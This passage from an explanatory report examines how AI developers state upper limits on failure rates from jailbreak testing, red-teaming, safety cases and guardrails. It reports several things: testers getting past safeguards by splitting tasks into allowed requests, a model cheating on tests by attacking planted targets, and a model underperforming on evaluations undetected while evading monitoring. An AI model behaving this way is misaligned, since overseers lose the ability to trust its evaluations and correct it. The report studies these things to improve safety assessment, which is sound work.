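Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated 2023 to May 2025. Only one result included the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none included the information about related trials needed to interpret it. The one complete result is presumably Claude 2's four failures in 328 prompts, which Kaur discusses at length.

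Reports of outside testing have similar gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes them as inconsistent between developers and even within a single company. It notes that system cards often mention outside evaluators without explaining their methods. Reviewers can rarely repeat the tests either. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. It found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google. Reviewers therefore usually have to work from the published counts.

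### How recent system cards word a clean result

Two system cards from September 2026 show some progress since the disclosures Kaur reviewed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. The model refused 98.3% of the prompts about severe violence, with an interval from 96.9% to 99.5%, which puts an upper limit of 3.1% on the success rate of such attacks. However, OpenAI wrote the prompts in advance to defeat earlier models, so they don't represent an attacker who adapts to this one.

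When a test finds no failures, OpenAI explains the limits of the result in words. In one test, models faced very hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking planted targets in the test system. GPT-6 Astra never mounted a substantial attack on these targets, while the previous model did so in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI cautions that this result does not show that GPT-6 Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and it expanded its caveats about such results six days after publishing the card.

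The text gives neither the number of runs nor an upper limit, but a reader can estimate the limit. The model legitimately solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. If this is a simple share of runs, there were at least 75, because one success in fewer runs would round to 1.4% or more. With 75 independent runs, the upper limit on the rate of attacks is 3.9%.

Another table in the card shows why a zero reported without the number of trials can mislead. In simulated workplaces, the model's rate of service disruptions was 0.0% without instructions to ask for confirmation and 0.3% with them. The instructions probably didn't cause disruptions, so the difference is more likely due to chance, but readers can't check this because the table omits the number of trials.

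Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports finding no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Anthropic rates severity by how much an attack adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can use it to cause real harm and how easily others can find it. The finding is therefore compatible with many less severe failures.

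The card also describes the outside tests behind this statement, in which testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Because the testers adapted their requests as they went, it would be wrong to divide 3 by 6,500 and claim a limit of 0.05%. They reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted work on fixing a flaw, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into requests its policy allows. Four of those ten sessions still ended with a working exploit, after a weaker model supplied critical steps. So k is 4 if the definition of failure includes exploits made with a second model's help, and 0 if it doesn't.

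Gray Swan's part of the testing comes closest to supporting a limit. Its automated attacker tried 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, and obtained useful information for none of the harmful queries and two of the dual-use ones. If the queries are independent samples of their kind, the 95% upper limit on this attacker's success rate is 3.0% for harmful queries and 6.2% for dual-use ones. Anthropic could have reported these limits without further testing.

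For GPT-6 Astra, four private organizations searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. Even if they were independent samples from a population of similar teams, four unsuccessful campaigns would only limit the success rate of such a team to 53%. OpenAI also told them which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, so their failures are stronger evidence than four failures without that help would be. But the card gives no success rate against a model known to be weak, so readers can't measure how strong the evidence is.

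Developers generally express overall risk in words too. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It considered several supporting claims weak, and would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are relevant evidence, but by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, they alone give only a 50% chance of going equally long again without a major incident.

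### Using a limit in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold T.

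The red team's results enter as evidence about the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Each tester tries to obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many succeed as the hours pass. Let a be the number of people who attempt the harm each year, D the damage from one success, f(t) the distribution of the time they are willing to invest, and S(t) the chance of success after time t. The annual risk is

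aD ∫ S(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. Safeguards reduce it by making each stage take longer. If someone needs r answers, would normally make Q requests a day and must spend a time E(r) on evasion, then

S_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = S_without safeguards(r/Q).

A limit on the failure rate could supply E(r). Suppose a novice needs 40 answers and makes two requests a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If each attempt to evade the safeguards has at most a 1.45% chance of success, one answer takes at least 69 tries on average, and 40 answers take about 2,760. At ten minutes a try, this adds about 57 eight-hour days. Suppose also that 20 people begin each year, and that half would spend 20 days but only a tenth would spend 77. The number who get all 40 answers then drops from ten a year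 to two.

This calculation assumes the 1.45% holds for every attempt, whatever the attacker has already learned, and the limit from the invented test doesn't establish that. If the first successful trick also works for the other 39 requests, evasion takes about a day and a half in total and the safeguards hardly reduce the risk. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by timing testers who can learn and reuse what they find, but the developer then extends the testers' curves into a trend with no stated confidence level.

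The argument that the test is cautious enough rests on four claims:

- the requests represent what real attackers would ask
- the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use
- the testers are on average more skilled than novices, and at least as well equipped and motivated
- the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment

The last claim has become harder to defend. Clymer and colleagues supported it partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to survive safety testing. In its September 2026 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected in adversarial tests designed to make it evade monitoring. This doesn't show that the model would do so unprompted, but a safety case can no longer assume that it lacks the ability.

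To cover changes after release, the safety case also commits the developer to keep testing and to correct the system within a month if the estimated risk approaches T. In a simulation with example numbers, a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards took three months to push the risk past T, because novices needed time to carry out their plans. The approach would not work for harms that take only a few days. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

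A limit on one failure rate supports only one of the claims in such a case. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and that simple ways of combining the claims often assume they are independent. Adding up each claim's chance of being wrong avoids that assumption. If ten supporting claims must all be true and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%.

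### Official thresholds

A safety case of this kind needs a numerical threshold to compare the risk with. For aviation, Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By contrast, they found that AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting risk.

They also point to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which emphasizes systematic modeling of potential harms. Their method estimates how often people will attempt an attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage would follow. Experts supply most of the estimates, and a simulation combines them into a statement such as "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". A red-team limit could inform the estimate for one of the steps, but the final figure would also depend on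 the experts' judgment, so its confidence would not have the guarantee that a sampling calculation provides.

Anthropic has a compliance framework covering both the EU code and California's law on frontier AI. In its September card, the company still rates the risk from misalignment as "low" without giving a number.

### Evidence that does not come from sampling failures

A test puts an upper limit on the average failure rate over a population, but a guardrail could assess each action just before the AI takes it. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes work by Bengio and colleagues on calculating an upper limit on the probability that a particular action breaks a safety rule. The guardrail would reject any action whose limit is too high. Because the calculation uses the current context, it doesn't depend on the test resembling deployment the way a failure-rate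 limit does.

The method considers many hypotheses about how the world works and uses the data to update each one's prior probability to a posterior probability. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so the guardrail searches for one that is still plausible and predicts a high probability of harm. The researchers derive limits for both i.i.d. data and the harder non-i.i.d. case.

Ville's inequality, which also gave the limit for a single adaptive attacker, shows how this can work without i.i.d. data. If the true hypothesis is on the list, its prior divided by its posterior has an expected value that never rises above 1. The probability that its posterior ever falls to 5% of its prior or lower is therefore at most 5%. The guardrail can keep every hypothesis above that cut-off and use the highest harm probability among them. Consider three hypotheses about one action:

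| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 94.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| B | 40% | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| C | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |

Hypothesis C has fallen to a tenth of its prior. This is still above the cut-off, so the upper limit on the probability of harm is 10%. The average probability of harm over all three hypotheses is about 0.01%. A guardrail that blocked actions with a limit above 1% would stop this one, and probably much useful work as well. Bengio lists such overcaution as an open problem.

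The guarantee also depends on correct posteriors and a prior broad enough to include the truth. The researchers tested the method only on toy problems where they could calculate the posteriors exactly. For a real system, a neural network would have to estimate them, and an AI might learn to exploit the network's errors. Someone would also have to turn safety rules written in ordinary language into events with definite probabilities.

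Another kind of evidence comes from theorems about training. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes to prove that a training process with enough good human data, computing power and other resources produces a system with a stated property, such as honesty. The team wants to combine these proofs with tests of behavior and studies of models' internals, because it thinks tests on current models are too weak alone and full formal verification may be too hard. It acknowledges that it is still far from such a safety case.

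Even a successful proof would usually guarantee the property in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Standard theory treats the exceptions as randomly distributed, but the team warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where they fall. The same problem applies to a failure-rate limit derived from red-team samples. A model that fails on 0.1% of cases satisfies a limit of 0.1% whether its failures are random or concentrated where they do the most damage.
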